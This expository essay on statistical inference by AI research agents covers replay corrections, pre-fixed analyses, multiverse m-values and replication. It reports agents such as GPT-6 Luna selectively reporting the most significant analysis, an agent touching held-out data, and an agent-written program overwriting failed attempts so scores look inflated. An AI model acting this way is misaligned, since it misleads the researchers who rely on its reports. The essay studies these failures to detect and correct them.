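Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly every significant finding for the number of tests they had run, but few readers would have noticed, because the p-value that an agent returned as its main result was never the corrected one. 85% of Luna's significant reports opened without giving any concrete reason to doubt the finding.

The corrections also used the wrong count, because the agents counted only the tests they happened to run. Correcting for a family of tests is valid however the agent chooses among them, but only if the family is fixed before anyone sees the data and contains every analysis the agent might report on any dataset.

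The economists demonstrated this on data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, where the minimum wage had risen, and Pennsylvania, where it had not. Sol, the agent, reported a p-value of 0.027, counted 26 analyses and corrected the p-value to 0.70, so the finding was no longer significant. On random subsets of the restaurants, it counted between 6 and 194 analyses. In at least a quarter of these runs it chose an analysis outside the original 26, which means that list was too short to make the correction valid. Across all the runs it reported 129 different analyses, and correcting for only 38 would raise 0.027 to 1.

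An agent's own corrections can also discard real effects. The economists collected 49 simulated trials in which the program raised employment and Sol had reported the same analysis. In 40 of them Sol corrected for 18 tests, and in the other nine it made no correction. Sol's corrections kept 30 of the 49 true findings. A correction based on how often Sol reports that analysis when the program has no effect kept 39.

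### Holding data back, or listing every analysis

The simplest remedy is to let the agent explore one part of the data and test its chosen analysis on the rest. The test is then valid however the agent searched, but it has less power because it uses less data. If the shop reserved half of its visitors for the final test of the green button, the power would fall from 59% to about 34%. The held-out part also works only once. If the agent sees a disappointing result there and goes back to exploring, the held-out data has influenced its choice of analysis too. Somebody also has to keep the agent from using the held-out part while it explores, as Sargsyan's test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed.

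A researcher can instead use all the data, list every permitted analysis in advance, and correct for the whole list. This is valid even if the agent always reports the smallest p-value, but each test loses power as the list grows. With 18 analyses, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.05/18, or 0.0028, and a test that had 80% power has about 42%. With 129 analyses, its power falls to about 23%. The list also has to exclude any analysis that nobody thought of beforehand, and finding such analyses is a large part of what an open-ended agent is for.

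### Replaying the agent

Conditional inference asks a narrower question: among all the datasets on which the agent would have reported this particular test, how often would the p-value be this small if the null were true? With a human analyst nobody can find out, because people remember what they saw. An agent, though, can start again from the same prompt with no memory of the first run. The economists' method uses this:

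1. The agent analyzes the full data and reports a p-value, *p*. It also saves a program that reruns only its chosen analysis.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, each with perhaps a tenth of the participants, and runs the saved program on each one. A subsample is favorable if its p-value is at or below *p*.
3. A fresh copy of the agent analyzes each subsample from the original prompt, without knowing about the first run.
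4. After the copy has committed to an analysis, it compares that analysis with the original. The two match if they use the same statistical model and the same null hypothesis.

Let *a* be the share of favorable subsamples in which the agent chooses the original analysis again, and *b* the share of the other subsamples in which it does. Then:

corrected p-value = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

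Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03, and its copies choose the same analysis in 60% of favorable subsamples and 25% of the others. Imagine 10,000 datasets in which the null is true. About 300 give a p-value of 0.03 or less, and the agent reports this analysis in 180 of them. It also reports the analysis in 2,425 of the remaining 9,700. Of these 2,605 reports, 180, or 6.9%, have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The corrected p-value is therefore about 0.07, which is not significant at the 0.05 level.

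The correction depends only on how *a* compares with *b*, so it does not require a list of the analyses the agent tried. If the agent chose the analysis equally often in both kinds of subsample, the p-value would stay at 0.03. If it chose the analysis only when the result was favorable, *b* would be 0 and the corrected p-value would be 1.

The table shows the correction for real datasets, recomputed from the rounded shares or taken from the economists' results, which agree.

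| Data and agent | Reported p-value | Chosen again, favorable subsamples | Chosen again, other subsamples | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, GPT-6 Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.043 |
| Restaurants, GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 0.051 |
| Restaurants, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 0.053 |
| Restaurants, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.041 |
| Immigration, GPT-6 Luna | 0.012 | 15.8% | 6.4% | 0.030 |

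On the restaurant data, the prompt asked Sonnet to lead with the most compelling result, but it declined in 97% of its runs and showed no selection of results. It mentioned Card and Krueger's study in 19% of the runs, so it may partly have been following the published analysis, but disguising the data barely changed its behavior. The same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the empty employment trials, so an agent's behavior on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

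Reviewing the finished reports would not have caught the selection. Two other models judged 99.5% of Luna's restaurant analyses to be methodologically sound. Luna chose between sensible options, such as counting all employees or only full-time equivalents, but it chose each one at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result.

### What the correction assumes

The economists prove that the corrected p-value is valid in large samples under these assumptions:

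- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, and each subsample is a small share of them. Time series and spatial data do not qualify.
- The test is well calibrated when nobody selects it, so that its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under a true null.
- The agent's tendency to choose the analysis when it looks favorable is at least as strong on the subsamples as on the full data.
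- The probability that the agent chooses this analysis does not shrink toward zero as the data grow.
- The agent's program does what the agent says it does, and its judgments about which analyses match are correct. The economists call this assumption "trust your agent".

They also require that nobody rewrites the prompt after seeing results, because a replay reproduces the agent's choices but not the user's.

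The assumption about subsamples is the hardest to check. An effect in a competing analysis may influence the agent's choice when it sees data on 2,000 people but be undetectable in data on 200. The replays would then underestimate the selection, and running more of them would not help. The method also has trouble with an agent told only to find something interesting, because the agent may never choose the same analysis twice. In the employment trials, Luna's copies chose the original analysis in 10% of favorable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. In 19 of the 99 usable trials they never chose it, so the method did not reject the null hypothesis.

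Even so, the correction worked well in the economists' experiments. They first tested it on a simple selection rule instead of an agent, so that they could calculate the exact answer. With 100 replays in each group, the corrected test reached the same decision as the exact test in 98% of 400 datasets. In the employment trials, with up to 640 replays per trial, the share of false findings fell from 98% to 5.1%, though with only 99 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. With the shuffled data from published studies, the share fell from 97% to 5.9%.

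The replay test again has less power, and it requires hundreds of extra agent runs. When the program really raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time and the replay test 49% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The test chosen in advance has an advantage because someone already knew to look at employment.

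### Fixing each analysis before its data arrive

When data arrive in batches, an agent can learn from each batch without invalidating its analysis of the next. Lock Before Reveal, the method in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, does this by requiring the agent to finalize its analysis of a batch before seeing that batch's outcomes. Those outcomes may then influence only the analysis of later batches.

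The researchers used real databases, such as product reviews and advertisements, to build randomized experiments in which the treatment had no effect. An agent could reduce the noise by adjusting for what each customer or product had done before the experiment. It had ten rounds to improve this adjustment and saw the estimated effect and p-value in each round. Eleven language models each analyzed 240 such experiments.

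| What the agent did | False positives, range over the eleven models | All models together |
|---|---|---|
| Searched on the complete data, then chose what to report | 9.6–12.5% | 11.1% |
| Fixed the analysis of each batch before seeing it | 5.4–7.9% | 6.8% |
| Used its first analysis, with no search | – | 7.5% |

Fixing the analysis first lowered the false-positive rate to the level of no search, which is still above 5%, so the remaining excess came from something other than the search and the timing rule cannot remove it. The order of events does explain the rest of the inflation. When the researchers reran the analyses proposed under the rule on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

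The 11% error rate is much lower than Luna's 98% because the agents here had fewer choices. They could vary only the adjustment, not the outcome or the treatment, so all the analyses gave similar answers. In the employment trials, an agent could switch to another outcome or another group of people.

Once the analysis of a batch is final, the only randomness left is in which units receive the treatment. Because the experimenter knows each unit's probability of treatment, they can correct the estimate so that any fixed model's prediction errors cancel on average. A badly chosen model therefore makes the estimate noisier but not biased.

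This method wastes less data than splitting. When the agents searched on three of the ten batches and estimated the effect from the other seven, their confidence intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment, because the lost data widened the intervals more than the better model narrowed them. A version of Lock Before Reveal that kept every useful adjustment gave intervals 13% to 17% narrower than with no adjustment. But the method requires known randomization, so it does not apply to most of the tables that POPPER searched. It also answers only one question, so an agent that switched from sales to ratings after the fourth batch would be averaging two different effects.

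### Agents with opposite beliefs

An agent's starting beliefs can also influence its choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data and the same question, but different personas. Twenty agents had a persona that believed immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and another 20 had a persona that believed the opposite. Every agent was told to analyze the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 models to report.

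The two groups reported effects in opposite directions. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analyzed the same survey. As a negative control, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years. A gap of 0.008 remained, about 40% of the original, even though the shuffling had removed any real effect.

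According to the logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap came from the next nine rounds, when they explored increasingly different models, and from the final choice, when each picked a model that suited its persona better than its average model did. Two agents saw almost the same small negative association early on. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as consistent evidence of less support, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it and added controls. Either reaction is defensible. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 reports on this and three other questions, and a majority of expert reviewers found none in 78% of a sample of 40 reports.

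Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", to judge a single report against alternative analyses. It is based on how results vary across reasonable analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value is based on how results would vary with new data under the same analysis. The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of reasonable analyses with a result at or below the reported one and the share with a result at or above it. If 2% of the analyses gave a result at or below the reported one, the m-value would be 0.04.

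They estimated this by pooling the models tried by agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas. The pool contained 4,392 models after review and cost about $100 to produce. If human teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% of all their results did, and 40% of the statistically significant ones.

The m-value has a different purpose from a corrected p-value and cannot replace one. A result can be typical of all reasonable analyses and still be false, for example if they all share a confounder. A result can also be unusual because one analyst handled the data better than the rest. The m-value also depends on which agents and personas supplied the comparison. Adding a persona with extreme views would make extreme results look more ordinary, even if the data stayed the same.

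Newer models also respond less to personas. When the three economists repeated the immigration experiment, they got a similar gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but almost none with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They first rebuilt the published data file, which had assigned some respondents to the wrong country, but the results were similar with either file. An agent that ignores its persona can still favor significant results. Luna's report for the think tank had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, but in the replays Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when it looked favorable as it was overall.

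### Does searching inflate the error rate?

Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that whether p-hacking raises the Type-I error rate depends on which test the rate is supposed to describe.

In Rubin's example, a researcher compares two groups and gets a p-value of 0.061. The researcher then removes an outlier, gets 0.032 and reports only the second result. Deborah Mayo, the philosopher who criticized the urn model, would count both tests as part of the procedure. If the two tests were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 9.8%, so the reported 5% would be wrong. (Two tests that differ by one observation are far from independent, so the true rate would be only slightly above 5%.)

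Rubin replies that the researcher made a claim about the second null only. The 9.8% is the error rate for a different claim, that at least one of the two nulls is false, and applying it to a single test mistakes the error rate of the pair for the error rate of each test. If a laboratory tests 20 athletes for drugs and publishes only the one positive result, testing the other 19 does not make that athlete's test less accurate.

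Rubin also points out that a researcher who keeps testing until something is significant would run a different number of tests on other data, so nobody can say how many tests to put into the formula. This is a fair objection to corrections that count tests, including the agents' own. The replay correction avoids it for agents because it measures the effect of the search directly.

The employment trials support part of Rubin's argument. Luna's chosen analyses rejected about 5% of the time on fresh data without an effect, so the search did not invalidate the tests themselves. But a reader of Luna's report sees the result on the data that Luna searched, where a significant finding appeared 98% of the time whether or not there was an effect. The nominal 5% does not apply to that result because it assumes that the analysis was chosen without searching the data.

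Rubin sets false discovery rates aside and concedes that hidden results can distort the wider scientific claim. If a researcher reports that green jelly beans are linked to acne but omits 19 tests of other colors that found no link, the claim that "jelly beans cause acne" rests on biased evidence, if the omitted tests were powerful enough to count as evidence against it. Rubin would rely on critics to ask about the other colors, which is difficult when an agent can test 300 combinations before writing its report.

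### What selection does to the share of true discoveries

Searching also lowers the share of discoveries that are true (PPV). If 10% of tested hypotheses are true and power is 80%, this share falls from 64% at a Type-I error rate of 5% to about 44% at 11.1%, the rate the eleven models reached by searching on the complete data.

The drop is much larger in the employment trials. Suppose an agent analyzes many trials, and the program raises employment by 6.2 points in some of them. Luna reported a significant finding in all 99 usable trials with this effect, but in 12 of them it picked an outcome that the program did not affect. The table combines these results with Luna's 98% rate in the trials with no effect. The other two columns use the power measured in the same experiment and an exact 5% error rate.

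| Trials in which the program works | True findings, Luna's own p-values | True findings, replay correction | True findings, test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 9% | 52% | 64% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 14% |

Luna's own p-values are uninformative here. Luna reports a significant result in almost every trial, so the share of its findings that are true is slightly below the share of trials in which the program works. The replay correction makes a rejection informative again. When half of the programs work, nine out of ten corrected findings are true.

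In the bottom row, nine out of ten corrected findings are false, even though the correction works as intended and brings the error rate of the selected test back to 5%. A perfect correction with no loss of power would raise the share of true findings only to the 14% in the last column, because adjusting the p-value cannot make more of the programs work.

Looking at the data first did raise the share of true hypotheses among those Luna tested. In the trials where the program worked, it affected four of the 18 combinations of outcome and date, so an agent choosing at random would have picked a real effect 22% of the time. Luna picked one in 87 of 99 trials. The replay correction then removed the false confidence that came from exploring the data. When the program did nothing, there were no real effects to find, so all five of Luna's findings that survived the correction in the 99 usable trials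 were false.

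## What replication adds

Even after the replay correction, nine out of ten significant findings are false if only 1% of the programs work. Correcting a p-value can't change that, but a second test on independent data can, because each significant result multiplies the odds that the finding is true.

### The odds after a second test

In the hypothetical screen of 20,000 genes, POPPER reported 1,740 regulators of IL-2, of which 116, or 7%, were real. Suppose a laboratory tests each of the 1,740 again on independent data, at an α of 0.05 and with 80% power. As with the shop's tests, each confirmation multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05 = 16. After *k* such tests:

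odds = original odds × (power / α)^*k*

The odds are 1 to 14 at the start, 16 to 14 after one further test, and 256 to 14 after two. The last two columns of the table show what happens if half of the false findings come from a bias that also affects every new dataset, for example because the tissue samples always differ in their share of T cells.

| | Real regulators | False findings | Share true | False findings, shared bias | Share true, shared bias |
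|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER's list | 116 | 1,624 | 7% | 1,624 | 7% |
| Confirmed once | 93 | 81 | 53% | 853 | 10% |
| Confirmed twice | 74 | 4 | 95% | 814 | 8% |

If errors are independent, two confirmations turn a poor list of findings into a good one, although 42 real regulators fail a test and are lost. If the tests share a bias, the first confirmation hardly improves the list and the second makes it worse, because biased findings always pass while a fifth of the real ones fail each time. Ioannidis wrote that in many fields, claimed findings may be just "accurate measures of the prevailing bias".

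A confirmation should also point in the same direction as the original result. Under a true null, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result in that direction only 2.5% of the time, so this requirement raises the share of true findings after one confirmation from 53% to 70%.

A failed replication lowers the odds that a claim is true but does not refute it. With these tests, it multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, so a finding that had an even chance of being true still has a 17% chance.

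The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends Ioannidis's formula for the probability that a finding is true to cases where at least *r* of *n* independent studies are significant. If the prior odds are 1 to 10 and power is 80%, that probability is 96% when two out of two studies are significant, but only 54% when at least two out of ten are. The formula assumes unbiased studies with identical designs. An agent with access to ten datasets can make ten attempts in an afternoon, so "replicated twice" means little without the number of attempts. The paper also cites a survey of links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 associations studied at least three times replicated consistently.

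A replication is also no more reliable than the method that produces it. If POPPER checked its own list on new data with the same power and error rate, it would multiply the odds that a gene is real by 7 instead of 16, and about 34% of the confirmed genes would be real. Using a model of a whole research community, McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, also found that whatever makes first findings unreliable makes replications unreliable too. They score each hypothesis by its number of published positive results minus its number of published negative ones. With a base rate of 10%, 80% power and an α of 0.05, most hypotheses with a score of 2 are true. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 60% power, a false-positive rate of 10% and many unpublished results, the score must be at least 5 for most hypotheses to be true.

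In their model, hiding failed replications lowers the share of true hypotheses at a given score, whereas hiding failed first tests often does no harm. An agent's memory should therefore record every failed replication. (It still needs a log of the first tests, to correct for their number.)

### An effect in at least two studies

Scientists usually combine studies by pooling them in a meta-analysis. The null of a pooled test is that none of the studies has an effect, so rejecting it shows only that at least one does. Replicability is the stronger claim that at least *u* of *n* studies have an effect, where *u* is 2 or more. Its null, the partial conjunction null, is that fewer than *u* of the studies have an effect.

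Benjamini and Heller published a test of this null in 2008. *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes the test as discarding the *u* − 1 smallest p-values and pooling the rest. For *u* = 2, it discards only the smallest. If the null is true in that case, at most one study has an effect, however strong. The remaining p-values are then at least as large as those of the studies without an effect, so pooling them cannot produce a significant result more often than the significance level allows.

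Fisher's method pools two p-values by multiplying them to get *P* and then calculating *P* × (1 − ln *P*). For 0.000001 and 0.5, the pooled p-value is about 0.000008. To claim an effect in both studies, the analyst uses the larger p-value, 0.5. The table adds two examples with three studies, using one-sided p-values that test for an effect in the same direction.

| p-values | Pooled: an effect in at least one study | An effect in at least two studies |
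|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 and 0.5 | 0.000008 | 0.5 |
| 0.000001, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.00001 | 0.28 |
| 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

The last set has the weakest pooled result but is the only one that supports a claim of replication. *Randomized p-values for multiple testing and their application in replicability analysis* (2019) also points out that one extremely small p-value can make a pooled result significant whatever the other studies found.

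Jaljuli, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews*, re-examined a medical meta-analysis of 17 studies that had been checked by leaving out one study at a time. The pooled effect stayed significant except when a study called SYNTAX was left out. At 95% confidence, the data establish a positive effect in at least one study, but not in at least two. Jaljuli and colleagues recommend that every meta-analysis report the p-value for *u* = 2, which they call the r-value. They add that a large r-value should not count against a treatment, since the studies may be too small.

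POPPER's product of e-values is also a pooled test, so a single result can decide it. Requiring support from at least two tests would mean discarding the largest e-value in each run. The four published runs would then end with products of about 1.3 for ZAP70, 7.0 for GRAP2, 0.4 for LCP2 and 1 for RAB39A, all below the threshold of 10. The rule would have kept an irrelevant result from deciding the RAB39A run, but POPPER would also have lost its correct verdict on GRAP2.

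An agent that tests many hypotheses in two datasets also has to correct for their number. Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini introduced the r-value for this purpose. It is the smallest FDR limit at which a hypothesis would count as replicated, much as a q-value is the smallest limit at which it would count as a discovery in a single study. *Assessing replicability of findings across two studies of multiple features* (2015) describes a simple version that applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the larger of each hypothesis's two p-values.

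Suppose the online shop repeats its experiment on ten changes with new visitors. The table shows the five changes that passed the first time. Each of the other five has a p-value above 0.1 in at least one experiment.

| First p-value | Second p-value | Larger of the two | r-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 0.006 | 0.3 | 0.3 | above 0.1 |
| 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.063 |
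| 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| 0.021 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Four of the changes have p-values below 0.05 in both experiments, but only one counts as replicated at an FDR limit of 5%. *Assessing replicability of findings across two studies of multiple features* proposes r-values that have the same guarantee and are typically much smaller for hypotheses selected in both studies.

None of these tests can distinguish an effect from a confounder present in every study. Studies with different weaknesses protect against such a confounder better than near-copies of one study do. For example, leukemia is more common among radiologists and among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Both groups were exposed to radiation, and it is hard to think of a confounder they share.

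### Rerunning, reanalyzing and replicating

Agents' reports use words such as "replicated", "confirmed" and "validated" for different checks. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) separates three of these checks and gives results for each from SCORE. In that project, 865 researchers checked papers from the social and behavioral sciences. The table adds the experiment, which SCORE did not treat as a separate category.

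| Check | What is new | What it can expose | Result in SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction: the same analysis of the same data | Nothing | Misreported numbers, missing steps | 74% of 143 papers approximately reproduced, 54% precisely |
| Robustness: another reasonable analysis of the same data | The analysis | Results that depend on one analytic choice | 74% of reanalyses of 100 papers reached the original conclusion |
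| Replication: the same question with new data | The sample | Chance, and choices made after seeing the data | 49% of 164 papers replicated |
| Experiment that changes the supposed cause | The source of the variation | Confounding | – |

A successful rerun of a paper's code on the same data doesn't change the odds that its finding is true. If chance produced a small p-value, the same code will produce it again, so every false positive passes. Rerunning the code is still worth doing. When papers shared both their data and their code, 91% approximately reproduced, compared with 38% when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

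Reanalyzing the same data adds only a little evidence that a finding is true. Suppose the test statistics from two reasonable analyses of one table have a correlation of 0.9 under the null, as they easily might. If the first analysis gives a false positive at the 0.05 level, the second has about a 59% chance of giving one too. Even if the reanalysis confirmed every true finding, it would multiply the odds that a finding is true by at most 1.7, raising the share of true findings in the gene list from 7% to at most 11%.

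A second agent that analyzes the same table is doing a reanalysis, not a new study. If it also runs on the same language model, it may make the same mistakes, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from an analyst who works differently. It is still useful for catching occasional slips, which vary from run to run.

An agent can test a hypothesis on new data without a laboratory by using a public dataset it has not used before, as long as its choice of hypothesis did not depend on that dataset. Randomly splitting one dataset gives two halves with independent noise, which protects against chance findings, but both halves contain the same confounders and measurement errors.

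### How often published findings replicate

The best-known estimate comes from the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 report on its repeats of 100 psychology studies. According to *Recent reproducibility estimates indicate that negative evidence is observed over 30 times* (2016), 36% of 97 significant findings were significant again. The New York Times (2026) gives 39% for all 100, and reports that fewer than half of the results held up when a similar project repeated 50 cancer-biology experiments on animals and human cells.

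*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), from the larger and newer SCORE project, covers 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The teams drew the papers at random but could attempt only those for which they had the resources and a willing researcher, and they finished 164 of 1,500 eligible papers. They obtained a significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers when each paper counts equally. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

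The replication success rate depends heavily on the definition of success, ranging from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria. The highest figure came from pooling each replication with its original study, which counts the original evidence again.

A replication rate of 49% doesn't mean that 51% of the findings were false. *Recent reproducibility estimates indicate that negative evidence is observed over 30 times* uses a formula that connects the two:

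replication rate = PPV × power + (1 − PPV) × α

Here, power means the power of the replications, and α is 0.025 because the effect has to point the same way as the original. The typical SCORE replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect of the published size. If that was its true power, about 48% of the original findings were real. If the real effects were smaller than published and the power was only 60%, the estimate rises to 81%.

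The power could have been even lower. If a real effect is 40% of its published size, as the drop from 0.25 to 0.10 suggests, a replication with 99.6% power to detect the published effect has only about 45% power to detect the real one. SCORE's success rate would then be equally consistent with a literature in which practically every finding was real but exaggerated and one in which half the findings were false and the rest kept most of their published size.

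*Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (2019) adds that most of the Open Science Collaboration's teams chose to repeat a significant result. This selection would lower the replication rate even if few of the findings had the wrong sign and every replication was exact. The paper's analysis detected a change in the true effect between the original study and the replication in only about 11% of the pairs.

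For almost 10% of SCORE's papers, the replication found a significant result in the opposite direction. This should happen about 2.5% of the time if the null is exactly true, and almost never if the original finding is right. Some effects may really differ between populations or periods, so a claim can be true where researchers first tested it and false elsewhere. For example, researchers have linked more than 70 regions of the genome to Crohn's disease in people of European ancestry, but have confirmed only a few of them in East Asian populations.

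### How accurate automated findings have been

No project like SCORE exists yet for findings made by agents. The published checks are narrower, and the agents' developers often chose which findings to check.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) present Kosmos, an agent that explores a dataset for up to 12 hours, writes about 42,000 lines of code, reads about 1,500 papers and reports what it found. They took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to check each statement without seeing Kosmos's code.

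| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

An analysis statement counted as accurate if the experts could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The 85.5% accuracy rate therefore mostly measures reproduction and robustness. It does not show how often Kosmos's findings hold in new data.

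The interpretations matter most to a reader, but there were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest the interpretations were less accurate because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. If a conclusion depends on five analysis statements and one interpretation, and errors are independent, all six are right only about 26% of the time.

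The Kosmos paper also presents seven discoveries in detail. Three match results that human scientists had already obtained, and four are new contributions. In one of the three, Kosmos analyzed the same measurements of mouse brains as the human team, and nine of its top 15 metabolites were the same as theirs. This is good evidence that Kosmos can do the analysis, but it adds no new evidence about the mice because the measurements were the same. An average report contains three or four discovery narratives, so the seven are a selection. For one of them, the team preferred the report from the eighth cycle of a 35-cycle run and rewrote its titles and summaries by hand.

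The follow-up checks show how easy it is to confuse reanalysis with replication. Kosmos claimed that a group of proteins in the brains of Alzheimer's patients declines slowly until a specific breakpoint and then faster. Mitchener and colleagues gave their data-analysis agent the same data and the claim, including the exact position of the breakpoint, and all five of what they call replication runs supported it. In five more runs on an independent dataset, the agent found that the corresponding genes were less active in diseased cells. This supports the decline but does not test the breakpoint, and these five runs count as one new study because they all used one dataset.

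The largest test so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors posted in November 2026. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports that agents recalculated headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested.

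Recalculating a study's results from its saved files confirms only that the report matches the output. In a journal that agents had founded, the agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each. One program overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer, so recalculating its score from the saved files would have given the same inflated score. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own study. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

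Reviewers that only read the text were poor at telling good studies from bad ones. They found the error in 11 of 16 flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so they were only 1.1 times as likely to raise it against a flawed draft as against a corrected one. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost about four cents each.

Interpretation was again weak. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of significance as proof that no effect existed.

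Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that AI agents produced more rigorous research than humans. Two Gemini models rated the text of 202 agent studies and matched human preprints, so the comparison measured how rigorous the studies looked to those models. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured replication pipeline. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

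### Findings confirmed in the laboratory

Some automated findings have passed tests on living cells. Google's research agent Co-Scientist suggested three existing drugs for liver fibrosis, and Gary Peltz, a Stanford scientist, chose two others. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that two of the agent's three drugs blocked fibrosis in human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. If two of the five drugs work, both would be among the agent's three 30% of the time even if the agent and the scientist were equally good at choosing. Google DeepMind presents the case as a positive example, so it cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

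In another case, about 950 Claude agents searched a sequence database for 21 hours and identified an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, notes that human scientists did all the biochemistry and have not yet worked out what the system does. They have confirmed only that the agents found something real.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) reviews the field and reports several such confirmations, but describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal. Estimating how often an agent's findings are true requires listing all of them and testing a random sample. If a laboratory tested 30 genes drawn at random from POPPER's 1,740 and confirmed two, the share of real regulators would plausibly lie between 1% and 22%. That range is wide, but it would rule out most of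 the list being right, which two confirmed genes picked as examples could not do.

### Trying to break a claim

Fa and Culjak propose a different use for analyses that take little effort to run. They want agents to search for ways a claim can fail and to publish those attempts with the result. They argue that a research agent's output should count as a hypothesis, not a conclusion, until experiments confirm it.

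They start by contrasting data analysis with software. A coding agent can run each program it revises, and each failed test removes a wrong version. When an agent revises a data analysis, the data stay the same and nothing shows which version is closer to the truth, so further analysis usually adds plausible stories that only an experiment, a control or new data can rule out. They concede that such scrutiny once took too much work to demand. But an agent that can produce an analysis with little effort can also try to refute it just as easily, so there is less excuse for omitting those attempts.

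In a demonstration of how flexible analysis can be, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, the other to find no link, and both had to make defensible choices. The first reported that an extra 10 units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported essentially no link (p = 0.855).

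The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, a range that includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent chose a less precise analysis that could not have detected such a small effect.

An agent told to break a claim can appear to succeed by choosing a weak test, just as an agent told to support one can search for a significant result. How much survival supports a claim depends on how often true claims survive the attack compared with false ones. If half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones survive, survival multiplies the odds that a claim is true by five. A laboratory could measure both rates by running the attacking agent on claims already known to be true or false.

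A criticism also has to be tested before it counts against a result. In the 936-agent study, an editor wrote code to check 276 of the referees' criticisms against each study's data. About half of the criticisms that the referees had called major (77 of 156) were serious enough to reverse the criticized study's main conclusion, as were 24 of the 120 minor ones.

Fa and Culjak see POPPER as evidence that agents can try to refute claims systematically, but POPPER only queries existing databases. They want agents to go beyond reanalysis and design experiments whose results would differ depending on which explanation is right. For gene A, that would mean switching the gene off in T cells and measuring IL-2.

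### More claims than anyone can check

Such experiments are scarce. Google DeepMind describes agents as making ideas abundant and easy to produce, while refuting them remains slow and expensive. Many scientists already struggle to get time in the facilities they need, automated laboratories suit only some fields, and cells grow at the same rate however fast an agent works. Checking an agent's written claims also takes skilled labor. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that one discovery narrative from Kosmos contains 25 claims, and they know of no automated method that reliably judges whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, sees the same imbalance across the sciences, including mathematics.

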